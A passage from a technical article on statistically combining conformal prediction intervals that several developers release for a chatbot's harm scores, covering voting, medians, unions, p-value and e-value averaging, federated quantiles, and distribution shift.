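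This guarantee is weaker than "conservatively valid" suggests. If five developers release 95% intervals and the combiner takes medians, the theorem guarantees at least 91.7% coverage, not 95%.

### How dependence decides the error

The bound of 2αK/(K+1) allows for the worst possible relationship between the developers' misses. The actual error depends on how often they miss together. For five intervals that each miss exactly 5% of the time, the merged result misses with the following probabilities:

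| Rule | Worst case | Identical intervals | Independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 5% | 5% | 0.00003% |
| Majority vote | 8.3% | 5% | 0.12% |
| Median merging | 8.3% | 5% | at most 0.12% |
| Intersection | 25% | 5% | 22.6% |
| Averaged endpoints | 25% | 5% | at most 22.6% |

Merging identical intervals changes nothing. If the five intervals miss the target independently, each with probability 0.05, the vote fails only when at least three of them miss, which has probability 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%.

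An example by Kuncheva and colleagues (2003), which Gasparin and Ramdas retell, gives the worst case for the vote. Suppose that exactly three of the five intervals miss on one occasion in twelve, with every group of three equally likely, and that none miss otherwise. Each developer belongs to three fifths of the groups, so its interval misses with probability 3/5 × 1/12 = 5%, as promised. But the vote misses whenever three intervals do, which has probability 1/12, or about 8.3%. This is the worst case because the misses always come in the smallest number that can make the vote miss.

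Real developers are unlikely to fail in such neat groups of three. Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Coverage in Combined Prediction Sets with Weighted p-values*, write that aggregation "inevitably weakens the overall guarantee", typically to 1−2α in the worst case. This is true of voting, but taking the union of the intervals does not weaken the guarantee.

Gasparin and Ramdas simulated a private-data setting close to the developers' situation. Ten agents each had 100 observations and reported an interval for the same mean, after adding random noise to protect individual records. In some runs, agents shared up to 90% of their observations with the agent before them. The agents aimed for 90% coverage, but because they used a cautious formula, their intervals covered the mean about 98.8% of the time. The majority-vote set was about 5% narrower than the individual intervals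 and covered the mean in practically all of the 10,000 repetitions. Estimating a fixed mean is easier than predicting a new item.

### Why separate data do not make the misses independent

If no two developers share data and the target is fixed, such as the chatbot's failure rate, then their intervals miss the target independently and the last column of the table applies. The combiner could then use a stricter rule. With five independent 95% intervals, keeping only the values that lie in at least four of them still gives 97.7% coverage.

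This does not work for the harm score of a new prompt. All five intervals are for the same prompt's score, so if the answer to that prompt is unusually harmful, all five are likely to be too low. Gasparin and Ramdas warn that a random target makes the misses dependent even when the intervals come from independent observations.

Suppose, for example, that one prompt in ten is hard. Each developer has an even chance of missing a hard prompt, depending on its own data, and never misses an easy one, so it misses 5% of the time overall. On a hard prompt, the five developers' misses are independent, and at least three of them miss with probability one half. The vote therefore misses 5% of all prompts, which is the same rate as a single developer and about 43 times the rate calculated by treating the misses as independent over all prompts.

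The vote can even miss more often than each developer does. If one prompt in 15 is hard and each developer misses it with probability 0.75, each misses 5% overall, but the vote misses 6.0%. Adding developers does not help. Suppose 9.8% of prompts are hard and each developer misses those with probability 0.51. Each developer still misses 5% of all prompts. With thousands of developers, however, a majority misses almost every hard prompt, so the vote's error approaches 9.8%. The error can therefore nearly reach the bound of 2α even when the developers' data sets are completely separate. An outsider who wants to claim coverage above 1−2α needs some evidence about how often the developers fail on the same prompts.

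### Running each developer at a stricter level

The simplest remedy is for each developer to release an interval with miscoverage level α/2, which gives the vote and the medians coverage of at least 1−α. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) applies this correction to majority votes among prediction sets for several inputs, such as images, that share one label. With an odd number of developers, the correction can be slightly smaller. For a 95% guarantee, five developers can each use a miscoverage level of 0.03, and three can each use 0.033, instead of 0.025.

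The cost in width depends on the tails of the errors. If the prediction errors have a normal distribution, then a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side. Five developers who want a 95% guarantee for their merged interval need the following:

| Merging rule | Level for each developer | Half-width in standard deviations | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 95% | 1.96 | none |
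| Vote or medians, using the exact bound for K = 5 | 97% | 2.17 | 11% |
| Vote or medians, using α/2 | 97.5% | 2.24 | 14% |
| Intersection or averaged endpoints | 99% | 2.58 | 31% |

These are the widths before merging, so the union may still be the widest. The increase in width is larger when the errors have heavier tails. For the developer with 20 calibration errors in the earlier example, going from α = 0.1 to 0.05 increases the half-width from 19.5 to 27.2, or by 39%. That developer could not take part in a merger at α/2 = 0.025, because split conformal prediction needs at least 39 calibration items to give a finite interval at that level.

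The developers have to make this correction before they release anything, because an outsider who receives only a 95% interval cannot work out the 97.5% interval, which depends on a private calibration error. The outsider therefore has to announce the merging rule and the confidence level of each interval in advance.

### Random order and random thresholds

Gasparin and Ramdas improve on the simple vote in two ways. The first applies to intervals that are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The combiner keeps only the values that lie in a majority of the first two intervals, a majority of the first three, and so on up to all K. The result is never larger than that of the ordinary vote, and its coverage is still at least 1−2α. Developers with different predictors do not produce exchangeable intervals, but the combiner can make them exchangeable by putting them in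 a random order. The result can depend heavily on that order, because every value kept must lie in both of the first two intervals.

The second improvement is a random threshold, and one version restores the full guarantee. The combiner draws a number U between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and keeps the values that lie in more than a share U of the intervals. If M of the K intervals miss c, then a share 1 − M/K contains it. The probability that U is at least this large is M/K. Averaging over M gives

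P(the merged set misses c) = E[M]/K ≤ α.

With five developers, the combiner is equally likely to require a value to lie in at least one, two, three, four or all five intervals, so it returns the union a fifth of the time and the intersection another fifth. Choosing one developer at random and using its interval also keeps the guarantee of 1−α. Gasparin and Ramdas know of no rule without randomisation that does so, apart from special cases such as independent intervals for a fixed target, and the union, which they note is too large. A random threshold between one half and 1 guarantees only 1−2α but gives a set no larger than the ordinary vote does.

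In a test on simulated data, these rules merged 20 split conformal intervals, each with a nominal level of 95%, from the same regression method with different settings. The ordinary vote covered 97% of new outcomes, and the version with the random order covered 93%. The random threshold between 0 and 1 gave 96% coverage, and the one between one half and 1 gave 92%. In another test, on data about the severity of Parkinson's disease, the vote merged intervals from four algorithms, with an average width of 29.5 points and 95.1% coverage. One of the algorithms, a random forest, had an average width of only 13.3 points with almost the same coverage. Merging was therefore much worse than using the best single interval, although a combiner would have to know in advance which algorithm was best.

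Randomisation also makes cheating possible, because a combiner with a stake in the result could keep redrawing the random number until it liked the answer. Gasparin and Ramdas recommend random rules for automated pipelines and fixed rules where people are involved. For a safety metric that a regulator or insurer will rely on, a fixed rule with a stricter level for each individual interval seems better, unless the random number comes from a public source and nobody can redraw it.

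### Averaging p-values

If developers are willing to release p-values as well as intervals, the combiner can merge the p-values. Each developer's interval is the set of candidate harm scores whose p-value exceeds α. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) point out that defining intervals this way takes more computation than using a single cutoff but makes combining easier. The obvious method, which Spjuth and colleagues used in 2018, is to average the K p-values for each candidate and keep the candidates whose average exceeds α.

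An average of valid p-values is not necessarily a valid p-value. A p-value is valid if it falls to α or below with probability at most α when the candidate is the true score. Suppose there are two developers, and the first p-value, P₁, is uniform between 0 and 1. Let the second be 0.10 − P₁ when P₁ is at most 0.10, and equal to P₁ otherwise. The second p-value is also uniform, so both are valid. But their average is exactly 0.05 whenever P₁ is at most 0.10, which happens 10% of the time, so a set built from the average to miss the true score at most 5% of the time would miss it 10% of the time.

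Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, credit Rüschendorf with the result that twice the average of several p-values is always a valid p-value, and that no factor smaller than 2 works in general. One way to prove validity, for α up to one half, uses the function g(p) = max(0, 2 − p/α), which falls linearly from 2 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 2α and then stays at 0.

1. If p is uniform, the expected value of g(p) is the area of a triangle with height 2 and base 2α, which is 2α. A more conservative p-value tends to be larger, so its expected value is no higher.
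2. The function g is convex, so g of an average is at most the average of the g's. If p̄ is the average of the K p-values, then the expected value of g(p̄) is also at most 2α.
3. Whenever p̄ ≤ α, g(p̄) is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, P(p̄ ≤ α) ≤ 2α.

The combiner can therefore recover a guarantee of 1−α by keeping all the candidates whose average p-value exceeds α/2. *Testing with p*-values* (2020) explains that the cutoff is halved to allow for any dependence among the p-values. It also gives a random cutoff, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2α, that has the same guarantee and three times out of four gives a smaller set than α/2 does. If the p-values are identical, their average equals each of them and needs no correction, as *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes.

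Vovk and Wang cite an older result by Rüger, which implies that twice the median of the p-values is also a valid p-value. For odd K, this is another form of the majority vote, because a candidate lies in more than half of the intervals exactly when more than half of its p-values exceed α, which happens exactly when the median p-value exceeds α.

### What averaging does to real p-values

Researchers in conformal prediction first averaged p-values to get more stable results. In *Aggregated Conformal Prediction*, Carlsson, Eklund and Norinder (2014) split one data set repeatedly, built a conformal predictor from each split, and averaged the results. They state as a proposition that the aggregated predictor is conservatively valid, and they infer this from the conservative validity of each component. The example with two p-values shows that this inference does not hold in general.

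In *On the calibration of aggregated conformal predictors* (2017), Linusson, Norinder and colleagues averaged p-values from ten models, each trained on a different part of the same data. With support vector machines, which change little when the training data change, the ten models gave similar p-values and the averages were close to uniform. With random forests of only five trees, which change a lot, the p-values were only loosely correlated. Each model's p-values were still uniform, but the averages clustered in the middle of the range.

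This happens because the average of several p-values, like the average of several dice rolls, is rarely as extreme as a single one. If five p-values are uniform and independent, their average is 0.05 or less with probability about 0.000008. So at small α the averaged set almost never misses, but it is much wider than it has to be. When α is above one half, the set misses more often than α permits. At α = 0.6, for example, it misses with probability 0.775. This may explain why the 2018 version of NDCP made no more errors than permitted at levels between 0 and 0.5. Developers with separate data and different predictors probably also have loosely correlated p-values.

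Linusson and colleagues conclude that averaging p-values "is not a valid approach in general", although they found it conservative at the small values of α used in practice. They also tried taking the median, which was conservative at small α but did better than the mean. An extension of Fisher's method, which assumes independent p-values, made too many errors.

The factor-of-two result already gave aggregated conformal predictors coverage of at least 1−2α, so Gauraha and Spjuth (2021) were a little too pessimistic in describing the predictors' theoretical validity as unproven. Nobody had proved coverage of 1−α, which is not guaranteed when the p-values can have arbitrary dependence.

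### Averaging e-values

The factor of two disappears if the developers release e-values instead of p-values. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as a nonnegative test statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that a candidate is the true harm score, and a large e-value is evidence against it. By Markov's inequality, the e-value of the true score reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so the set of candidates with e-values below 1/α contains the true score with probability at least 1−α.

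The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so if each of the K e-values has an expected value of at most 1, their average does too, however the e-values depend on one another. The combiner can therefore average the developers' e-values for each candidate and keep the candidates whose average is below 1/α. The resulting set has the full 1−α coverage guarantee.

A developer can get an e-value from its calibration scores by dividing the new item's score by the average of all n+1 scores, including the new one:

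e(y) = (n+1) × s(y) / (S₁ + … + Sₙ + s(y)),

where s(y) is the nonconformity score that the new item would have if y were its true harm score. If we calculated this ratio for each of the n+1 items in turn, the ratios would add up to n+1. Exchangeability gives them all the same expected value, which must therefore be 1.

E-values give wider intervals than p-values. The 20 calibration errors in the earlier example add up to 171, so a candidate with error s has an e-value of 21s/(171+s). For a 90% set, the developer excludes candidates whose e-value is at least 10, which requires an error of more than 155 on a scale that only goes up to 100. The p-value method gave a half-width of 19.5 from the same data. A score that rises more steeply with the error narrows the interval. Squared errors give a half-width of 46, and fourth powers give 30. For a majority vote with a 90% guarantee, the developer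 would have to release a 95% interval, whose half-width of 27.2 is not much narrower. But the developer has to choose the power before it looks at the calibration errors.

An ordinary interval can also serve as a crude e-value, equal to 0 for candidates inside it and 1/α for those outside. Gasparin and Ramdas note that their proof for the majority vote amounts to averaging such e-values. The average reaches 1/α only if every interval excludes the candidate, which gives the union and its guarantee of 1−α. It reaches 1/(2α) if at least half of them do, which gives the majority vote and 1−2α. So if a combiner has only the intervals, averaging these e-values produces the same rules it already had.

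To do better, the developers must release an e-value for every candidate. These e-values reveal less than a full set of p-values would. A combiner who knows which score a developer used could work out the developer's prediction, the size of its calibration set and the sum of its calibration scores, but not the individual scores.

Vovk (2026), in *Aggregation in conformal e-classification*, tested averaged e-values in simulations. He argues that theory and practice don't match for p-values, because aggregation can double the guaranteed error while the observed error usually stays about the same. With e-values the guarantee does not change. The results are averages over 10,000 simulations, each with a new data set of 12,000 labels. In one example with a fixed data set, e-values from 1,000 different splits into training and calibration parts fell into two clusters, one above 800 and one below,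 so a single split could be misleading. The average was much more stable. The best split proportion varied with the number of possible labels, and Vovk suggests averaging over many proportions when there is no good reason to prefer one. These experiments used categories rather than intervals, and one owner's data rather than several, so the width of averaged e-value intervals from separate developers remains an open question.

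## Proofs for test sets of unequal size

Suppose several developers red-teamed the same open-weight chatbot with prompts drawn from one population, but one has 50 calibration items and another has 5,000. The guarantee for merging stays the same, because it requires only that each interval miss with probability at most α, and a split conformal interval does so with a calibration set of any size. Majority voting and median merging then cover with probability at least 1−2α.

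Average coverage depends on the number of items, n, only through rounding. When no scores tie, a 95% interval has average coverage of 96.1% with 50 items and 95.0% with 5,000.

A calibration set can still be too small to give a finite interval. Even a finite interval from a small set may cover far less than 95% of new prompts if the developer happened to draw easy prompts for calibration.

### Developers with fewer than 19 items

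Split conformal prediction uses the score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, which exists only if (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n. Solving for n gives

n ≥ 1/α − 1,

which is 19 for a 95% interval and 99 for a 99% interval. With 18 items, even the largest error covers a new one with probability only 18/19, or 94.7%, so the method has to return the whole scale.

The minimum number of items rises if the merged interval must have a 95% guarantee. With three developers, each would release an interval with α = 0.033, which requires at least 29 items. With five, each would use α = 0.03, which requires at least 33.

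An infinite interval always contains the true value, so it cannot reduce the coverage of a majority vote, but it counts as a vote for every value. With one infinite interval among five, a value needs only two votes from the other four. With two, it needs only one vote from the other three, so the majority vote returns their union. With three, it returns the whole scale. The combiner can avoid this by dropping developers with too few items. Whether an interval is infinite depends only on n and α, not on the errors, so dropping it does not weaken the guarantee for the rest.

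A developer with few items could also release an interval at a lower confidence level. Gasparin and Ramdas show that if the intervals have different miscoverage levels, the vote misses with probability at most twice their average. For three developers, the factor is 1.5. If one developer has only nine items and releases a 90% interval while the other two release 97.5% intervals, the average miscoverage level is 5%. The vote therefore misses at most 7.5% of the time, the same bound as for three 95% intervals.

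### Coverage for the calibration set actually drawn

The 95% in a conformal guarantee is coverage averaged over possible calibration sets. Calibration-conditional coverage, also called training-conditional coverage, is the share of new prompts that a developer's intervals cover given the calibration set it drew.

If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, we can work out exactly how this coverage varies:

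1. Let F(s) be the share of new prompts with a score of s or less. Once the developer has calculated its half-width q, its intervals cover a share F(q) of new prompts.
2. A random score has a 30% chance of being among the lowest 30% of scores, and likewise for any other percentage. So F(S₁), …, F(Sₙ) are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Since q is the k-th smallest score, F(q) is the k-th smallest of these n numbers.
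4. The k-th smallest of n such numbers has a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. Its mean is k/(n+1), which is the average coverage, and its standard deviation is

√( k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)) ).

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this result and show that ties can only shift the distribution upward. For a 95% interval it gives the following figures:

| Calibration items | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 95% | The unluckiest 5% of sets cover less than |
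|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95.0% | 0.048 | 38% | 85.4% |
| 50 | 96.1% | 0.027 | 28% | 90.9% |
| 500 | 95.0% | 0.010 | 47% | 93.3% |
| 5,000 | 95.0% | 0.003 | 49% | 94.5% |

Even with 5,000 items, a developer has almost an even chance of ending up below 95%, but the shortfall will probably be a fraction of a percentage point. With 19 items, the shortfall could easily be ten points. An outsider who sees only the interval cannot tell which of the two developers produced it.

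Average coverage requires only exchangeability, but the Beta distribution requires independent draws. Suppose a developer has a fixed bank of 20 graded prompts, picks 19 at random for calibration, and treats the last one as new. These prompts are exchangeable, so the 95% guarantee holds. But once the 19 are picked, only one prompt is left, so the coverage for that calibration set is zero if the remaining prompt has the largest error in the bank, which happens one time in 20, and 100% otherwise.

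With independent draws, a developer can guarantee coverage for its actual set, except with a small probability δ. To do this, it uses an error higher in the sorted list, chosen so that the Beta distribution puts at most δ of its probability below 1−α. For 95% coverage with δ = 0.05, it needs at least 59 items, because the largest of n errors covers less than 95% of new ones with probability 0.95ⁿ. A developer with 59 items would use its largest error, and one with 5,000 would use the 4,776th smallest instead of the 4,751st, which makes little difference to the width.

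The same distinction applies after merging. Once three developers have drawn their calibration sets, each developer's intervals have an actual miss rate, and a majority vote among the three misses at most 1.5 times the average of these rates. If the developer with 50 items draws an unlucky set and its intervals cover only 90.9% of new prompts, while the other two developers' intervals cover 95%, the bound on the vote's miss rate is 9.6%, compared with 7.5% if all three covered 95%.

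To guarantee the 7.5% for the sets actually drawn, each developer can use δ/3 in place of δ. By the union bound, all three then have miss rates of at most 5% with probability at least 1−δ. For δ = 0.05, each developer needs at least 80 items.

### Weighting the vote by size

Giving a developer with 5,000 items more weight than one with 50 seems natural. A weighted vote keeps each value covered by intervals that together carry more than half of the total weight. The 1−2α coverage bound also holds for this vote, because the intervals that miss the true value still carry at most a share α of the weight in expectation.

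Weighting by size therefore leaves the guarantee unchanged but improves the coverage for the sets actually drawn. Suppose two developers have 50 items each and three have 1,000 each. The average of their actual miss rates has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points with equal weights and 0.4 points with weights proportional to size.

The drawback is that small developers may lose all influence. In this example, each large developer has 32.3% of the weight and each small one has 1.6%. Any two large developers form a majority, but one large developer and both small ones do not, so the small developers' intervals never affect the result. With test set sizes of 50, 500 and 5,000, the largest developer alone has 90% of the weight. The merged interval is then that developer's own interval, with coverage of at least 1−α.

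The combiner still has to fix the weights before it sees the intervals, because if it favors narrow ones, it may pick those whose developers happened to draw easy calibration items. Suppose several developers use the same predictor and have 19 items each, so that each half-width is the developer's largest error on those items. Each interval has 95% coverage, but the narrowest of three covers only 91.0% of new prompts on average, and the narrowest of ten covers 85.9%.

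Weighting test sets by size is safe if each developer decides how many items to collect before looking at any scores. If a developer keeps adding prompts until its errors look small, n depends on the data, and the guarantee fails for both the pooled interval and the developer's own.

Weighting by size also requires developers to tell the combiner their n_k, which stays secret in the 2019 version of NDCP. A finite split conformal interval does not reveal n_k, but published weights reveal the relative sizes, so anyone who knows one developer's n_k can work out the rest. Developers may not want competitors or regulators to know how much they test. They could also exaggerate their sizes to gain influence over the result, though this would not invalidate the 1−2α guarantee if they chose the false sizes before seeing any scores. Equal weights avoid both problems and give the same average guarantee,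 so they seem the better default when sizes are private.

### Taking a quantile of quantiles

The 1−2α bound allows for developers using different predictors whose failures may be correlated in unfavourable ways. If all the developers use the same predictor and the same nonconformity score, the combiner can calculate the coverage exactly and get the full 1−α. *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars et al., 2023) introduced a method that does this while the data stay with their owners ("federated") and each owner sends only one message ("one-shot").

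For K developers with n calibration items each, the method works as follows:

1. The developers agree on a predictor and a score, such as the absolute error. The predictor must come from data outside all of their calibration sets.
2. The combiner uses K, n and α to choose two positions, ℓ and k, and announces ℓ.
3. Each developer calculates its n calibration scores and sends the ℓ-th smallest.
4. The combiner sorts the K numbers it receives and takes the k-th smallest, q.
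5. For any new prompt with predicted harm score ŷ, the interval runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

Each developer sends one quantile of its scores, so q is a quantile of quantiles. The combiner can use q for any number of new prompts without contacting the developers again.

Suppose five developers have ten calibration items each, too few for any of them to produce a finite 95% interval alone. For α = 0.05, the method sets ℓ = 10 and k = 4, so each developer sends its largest error and the combiner takes the second largest of the five. If the five numbers are 12.7, 14.1, 16.8, 19.5 and 27.2, then q is 19.5.

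The coverage in this example depends only on ranks. The new score and the 50 calibration scores are each equally likely to be the largest, so the new score is not the largest with probability 50/51. In that case, we set aside the ten scores from the developer that holds the largest. The new score is equally likely to take any rank among the remaining 41, so it is below the largest of the other 40 with probability 40/41. The largest of those 40 is q, the second largest of the five numbers sent. Coverage is therefore 50/51 × 40/41, or 95.6%. With all 50 scores in one place, ordinary split conformal prediction would give 49/51, or 96.1%.

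For other positions, the calculation uses the Beta distribution again. An interval based on one developer's ℓ-th smallest score has a coverage that follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n+1−ℓ. The combiner takes the k-th smallest of K such scores, so the average coverage is the expected value of the k-th smallest of K independent Beta variables:

M(ℓ, k) = ∫₀¹ P(fewer than k of the K Beta variables are at most t) dt.

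This depends on K, n, ℓ and k but not on the distribution of the scores. The combiner calculates M for the possible pairs and picks the pair with the smallest M that is at least 1−α. In the example, the next-best candidates fall below 1−α. Using each developer's second-largest error gives at most 93.0%, and taking the third largest of the five maximums gives 92.6%.

When n = 1, every developer sends its only score and the combiner runs ordinary split conformal prediction on those scores. When n is very large, every developer's quantile is close to the true one, so it hardly matters which one the combiner picks. An earlier proposal was to average the developers' quantiles, but this has no proof of coverage. With one item per developer, it would set q to the average error, which many new errors would exceed.

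*Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping the developers' scores separate loses little compared with pooling them. A finite interval requires 1/α − 1 items in total across all developers, the same minimum as for pooled data. With 200 developers, 20 items each and α = 0.1, average coverage is 90.004%, compared with 90.002% for pooled data. Coverage for the sets drawn varies a little more, with a standard deviation of 0.60 percentage points instead of 0.47.

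The 2024 paper also gives a version that guarantees, with probability 1−δ, coverage for the sets actually drawn. For 95% coverage and δ = 0.05, this requires 59 items, which can again be spread over all the developers. Five developers with 12 items each would have enough if each sent its largest error and the combiner took the largest of those.

The number each developer sends is still one of its private calibration scores, so the 2023 paper includes a version with differential privacy. This guarantees that changing any one item would barely alter the probabilities of what the developer sends. Each developer adds randomness to its quantile, and the combiner asks for a higher position to compensate. Coverage remains at least 1−α, but in experiments on two data sets the intervals quickly became too conservative as the privacy requirement got stricter.

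### Local quantiles from unequal test sets

The same method works when developers have different numbers of items, but each developer then needs its own position ℓ_j. Trying every combination of positions could take too long, so Humbert and colleagues fix ℓ_j = ⌈(n_j+1)(1−α)⌉, the usual position for split conformal prediction, and choose only k. The formula for M is the same, except that the K Beta variables have different parameters.

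With α = 0.05, three developers with 50, 500 and 5,000 items send their 49th, 476th and 4,751st smallest scores, and the combiner takes the middle one. For these sizes, the formula gives an average coverage of about 95.2%. Because the developers share a predictor, their intervals have the same center, so median merging would return exactly the interval with the middle half-width. A combiner that knows the developers share a score can therefore claim 95% coverage for this merged interval, whereas the general theorem for three developers guarantees only 92.5%.

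A developer with fewer than 19 items would have to send infinity, because its fixed position ℓ_j is larger than n_j. The theorem allows any positions chosen without looking at the scores, so such a developer can send its largest error instead, and the combiner recalculates k.

Humbert and colleagues tested the version for unequal sizes with 4,000 items in total and α = 0.1. Average coverage was 90.3% with four developers and 90.2% with 25, so the intervals were only slightly conservative. However, they assigned each item to a developer at random, which makes the test sets nearly equal in size. With four developers, a typical test set is within about 3% of 1,000 items. The proof covers much larger differences in size, but these results do not show how conservative the intervals would be in those cases.

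Unlike an equal-weight vote, this method requires the true size of every test set. If a developer misreports n_j, the combiner may choose the wrong k, and coverage could fall below 1−α.

The method also assumes that all the calibration scores and the new score are independent draws from one distribution. The prompts may differ between developers, as long as the shared predictor's errors have the same distribution for every developer. That is plausible if several teams test one chatbot with prompts sampled from one bank, but much less plausible if each developer tests its own chatbot with its own attacks. A developer with harder prompts would send a larger quantile regardless of how many items it had, and the Beta calculation does not account for this.

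## Proofs for test sets drawn from different distributions

The results so far assume that all developers sample from one population, or at least that their errors have the same distribution. In practice, developers test different chatbots with different attacks. Developer k's 95% interval then has 95% coverage for new items from that developer's population, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any level of coverage for items from other populations.

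### Miss rates under the target

Let αₖ be the probability that developer k's interval misses the target, which may come from a population that developer k never sampled. The bound that Gasparin and Ramdas prove for unequal miscoverage levels still applies, so a majority vote with fixed weights wₖ has coverage of at least

1 − 2 Σ wₖαₖ.

With equal weights, the bound also holds for median merging, and with three developers the factor of 2 again drops to 1.5. If the three developers' intervals fail to cover the target 5%, 8% and 12% of the time, the average miss rate is 8.3%, so the merged interval covers the target at least 87.5% of the time.

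The combiner doesn't know these miss rates. Gasparin and Ramdas allow for this, and they give broken exchangeability and malevolent participants as possible reasons for a miss rate above α. An honest developer doesn't know its αₖ either, unless it has graded some items from the target population.

We can bound αₖ if we know how far apart the two populations are. Let dₖ be the total variation distance between the scores in developer k's population and the scores that its predictor would produce on the target population. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The interval misses when the score exceeds q, so moving to the target population can raise the miss rate by at most dₖ, and αₖ ≤ α + dₖ. Suppose 10% of the target prompts use a new attack and the rest resemble the developer's own. Then dₖ is at most 0.1, and a 95% interval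 still covers at least 85% of the time. If this holds for all three developers, the vote covers at least 77.5% of the time.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a more general bound, in which every calibration item has a fixed weight. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes it as

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ),

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of calibration item i after rescaling, Z is the list of calibration items followed by the new item, Zⁱ is the same list with item i and the new item swapped, and d is the total variation distance. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a developer can limit the loss by giving more weight to recent items. That may be sensible when attacks change quickly, but the developer has to guess which items resemble the target. Nobody can calculate the distance from the intervals alone.

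The bound from average miss rates is too pessimistic if only a minority of developers sampled from the wrong population. Suppose one of five intervals always misses and the other four each miss 5% of the time. The average miss rate is 24%, so the bound guarantees only 60% coverage. But the vote fails only if at least two of the other four intervals also miss. Those four have 0.2 misses on average, so by Markov's inequality the probability of two or more is at most 10%, and coverage is at least 90%. If two of the five intervals always miss, coverage is at least 85%, and if three do, there is no guarantee. The same figures apply to median merging, so both rules still guarantee some coverage when a minority of developers sample from the wrong population or report dishonest intervals.

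### Three valid intervals that merge badly

Now suppose most developers' score distributions differ from the target distribution. Three developers test their own chatbots on prompts from the same public bank. The first two chatbots' harm scores are spread evenly between 0 and 20. The third chatbot has weaker safeguards, and its scores are spread evenly between 60 and 80. The prompts do not help predict the scores, so the developers always predict the midpoints, which are 10, 10 and 70. With large calibration sets, the first two developers' 95% intervals run from 0.5 to 19.5 and the third's from 60.5 to 79.5.

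An insurer wants an interval for the harm score of an answer from one of these chatbots, but does not know which chatbot. Median merging gives 0.5 to 19.5. This interval covers 95% of the answers from the first two chatbots and none from the third, although each developer's interval is valid for its own chatbot. Coverage is 63.3% if a third of the answers come from each chatbot, and 9.5% if 90% come from the third.

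Other merging rules have similar problems:

| Rule | Merged set | Coverage for chatbots 1 and 2 | Coverage for chatbot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians or majority vote | 0.5 to 19.5 | 95% | 0% |
| Averaged endpoints | 20.5 to 39.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Intersection | empty | 0% | 0% |
| Random threshold between 0 and 1 | varies | 63.3% | 31.7% |
| Average p-value above 0.05 | 0.75 to 19.25 and 61.5 to 78.5 | 92.5% | 85% |
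| Union | 0.5 to 19.5 and 60.5 to 79.5 | 95% | 95% |

Averaging the endpoints gives an interval that contains no score any chatbot ever gets. The random threshold, which kept the full 1−α guarantee when the developers shared a target, also fails here.

Giving each developer more than 19 calibration items does not help. The first two developers' errors never exceed 10, so any finite interval they release lies between 0 and 20. The median of the three upper endpoints is therefore at most 20, and the merged interval misses every answer from the third chatbot. Releasing 99.9% intervals does not help either. Running each developer at α/2 is a remedy only when the intervals share a target.

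With equal shares of answers, the average miss rate in this example is 47.2%, so the bound guarantees coverage of at least 29.2%, which is correct but of little use to an insurer. The combiner also couldn't have calculated the bound, because the miss rates depend on each chatbot's share of the answers and on how often one chatbot's scores fall in another developer's interval.

A careful combiner would notice that the third interval is far from the other two and could publish all three instead of the medians. But agreement between the intervals would not show that they are valid, because three nearly identical intervals could all miss if the new prompt used an attack that no developer had tested.

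### Why the union covers any mixture

The union is the only rule in the table with 95% coverage for every chatbot. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, prove that this is true in general. The union has coverage of at least 1−α for any mixture of the developers' populations, even if the combiner does not know the weights. Their proof takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose the new item comes from developer k's population. Developer k's interval then misses with probability at most α.
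2. The union contains developer k's interval, so it can miss only when that interval does. Its miss probability is also at most α, however bad the other intervals are.
3. If the item comes from developer k with probability πₖ, the union's overall miss probability is an average of the K separate miss probabilities with weights πₖ. Each is at most α, so the average is too.

Yang and Jin describe this as taking the largest p-value. A candidate harm score lies in at least one interval exactly when its largest p-value is above α.

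The proof covers one developer at a time, so developers may have test sets of any size, use different predictors and share data. Of the rules that need only the intervals, the union is therefore the one whose guarantee holds when test sets differ in both size and distribution.

The probability still averages over the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, and the weights must not depend on the sets they did draw. If a critic found out which developer had an unlucky calibration set and took all the new items from that developer's population, coverage could be lower. Developers can guard against this by using the stricter positions for calibration-conditional coverage, with δ/K in place of δ. Then with probability at least 1−δ, all K intervals have enough coverage for the sets actually drawn, and so does the union under every mixture, even one chosen later.

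Small test sets are a bigger problem here than when the developers share a target. If one developer has too few items for a finite interval, the union is the whole scale. With a shared target the combiner can drop that developer, but here dropping it removes the coverage guarantee for its chatbot's answers. If that chatbot produces 5% of all answers, the remaining intervals guarantee coverage of only 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. It is better for the small developer to release a 90% interval. The union then misses with probability at most 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.10, which is 5.25%.

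The 2018 version of NDCP averages the p-values, which also guarantees some coverage under every mixture. The average of K p-values is at least 1/K times any one of them, so if the average is α or less, the p-value from the developer whose population produced the item is at most Kα. That happens with probability at most Kα. For three developers and α = 0.05, this guarantees 85% coverage, exactly the coverage for the third chatbot in the table. Lowering the cutoff to α/K restores the full 1−α, but the set then always contains the union, so it has no advantage over the union.

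### The cost in width

In the example, the union has a total length of 38 points, twice the length of each developer's interval. If the insurer requires one unbroken interval, the combiner has to fill the gap, and the result runs from 0.5 to 79.5. That is more than four times as long as any of the original intervals, although no chatbot ever scores between 20 and 60.

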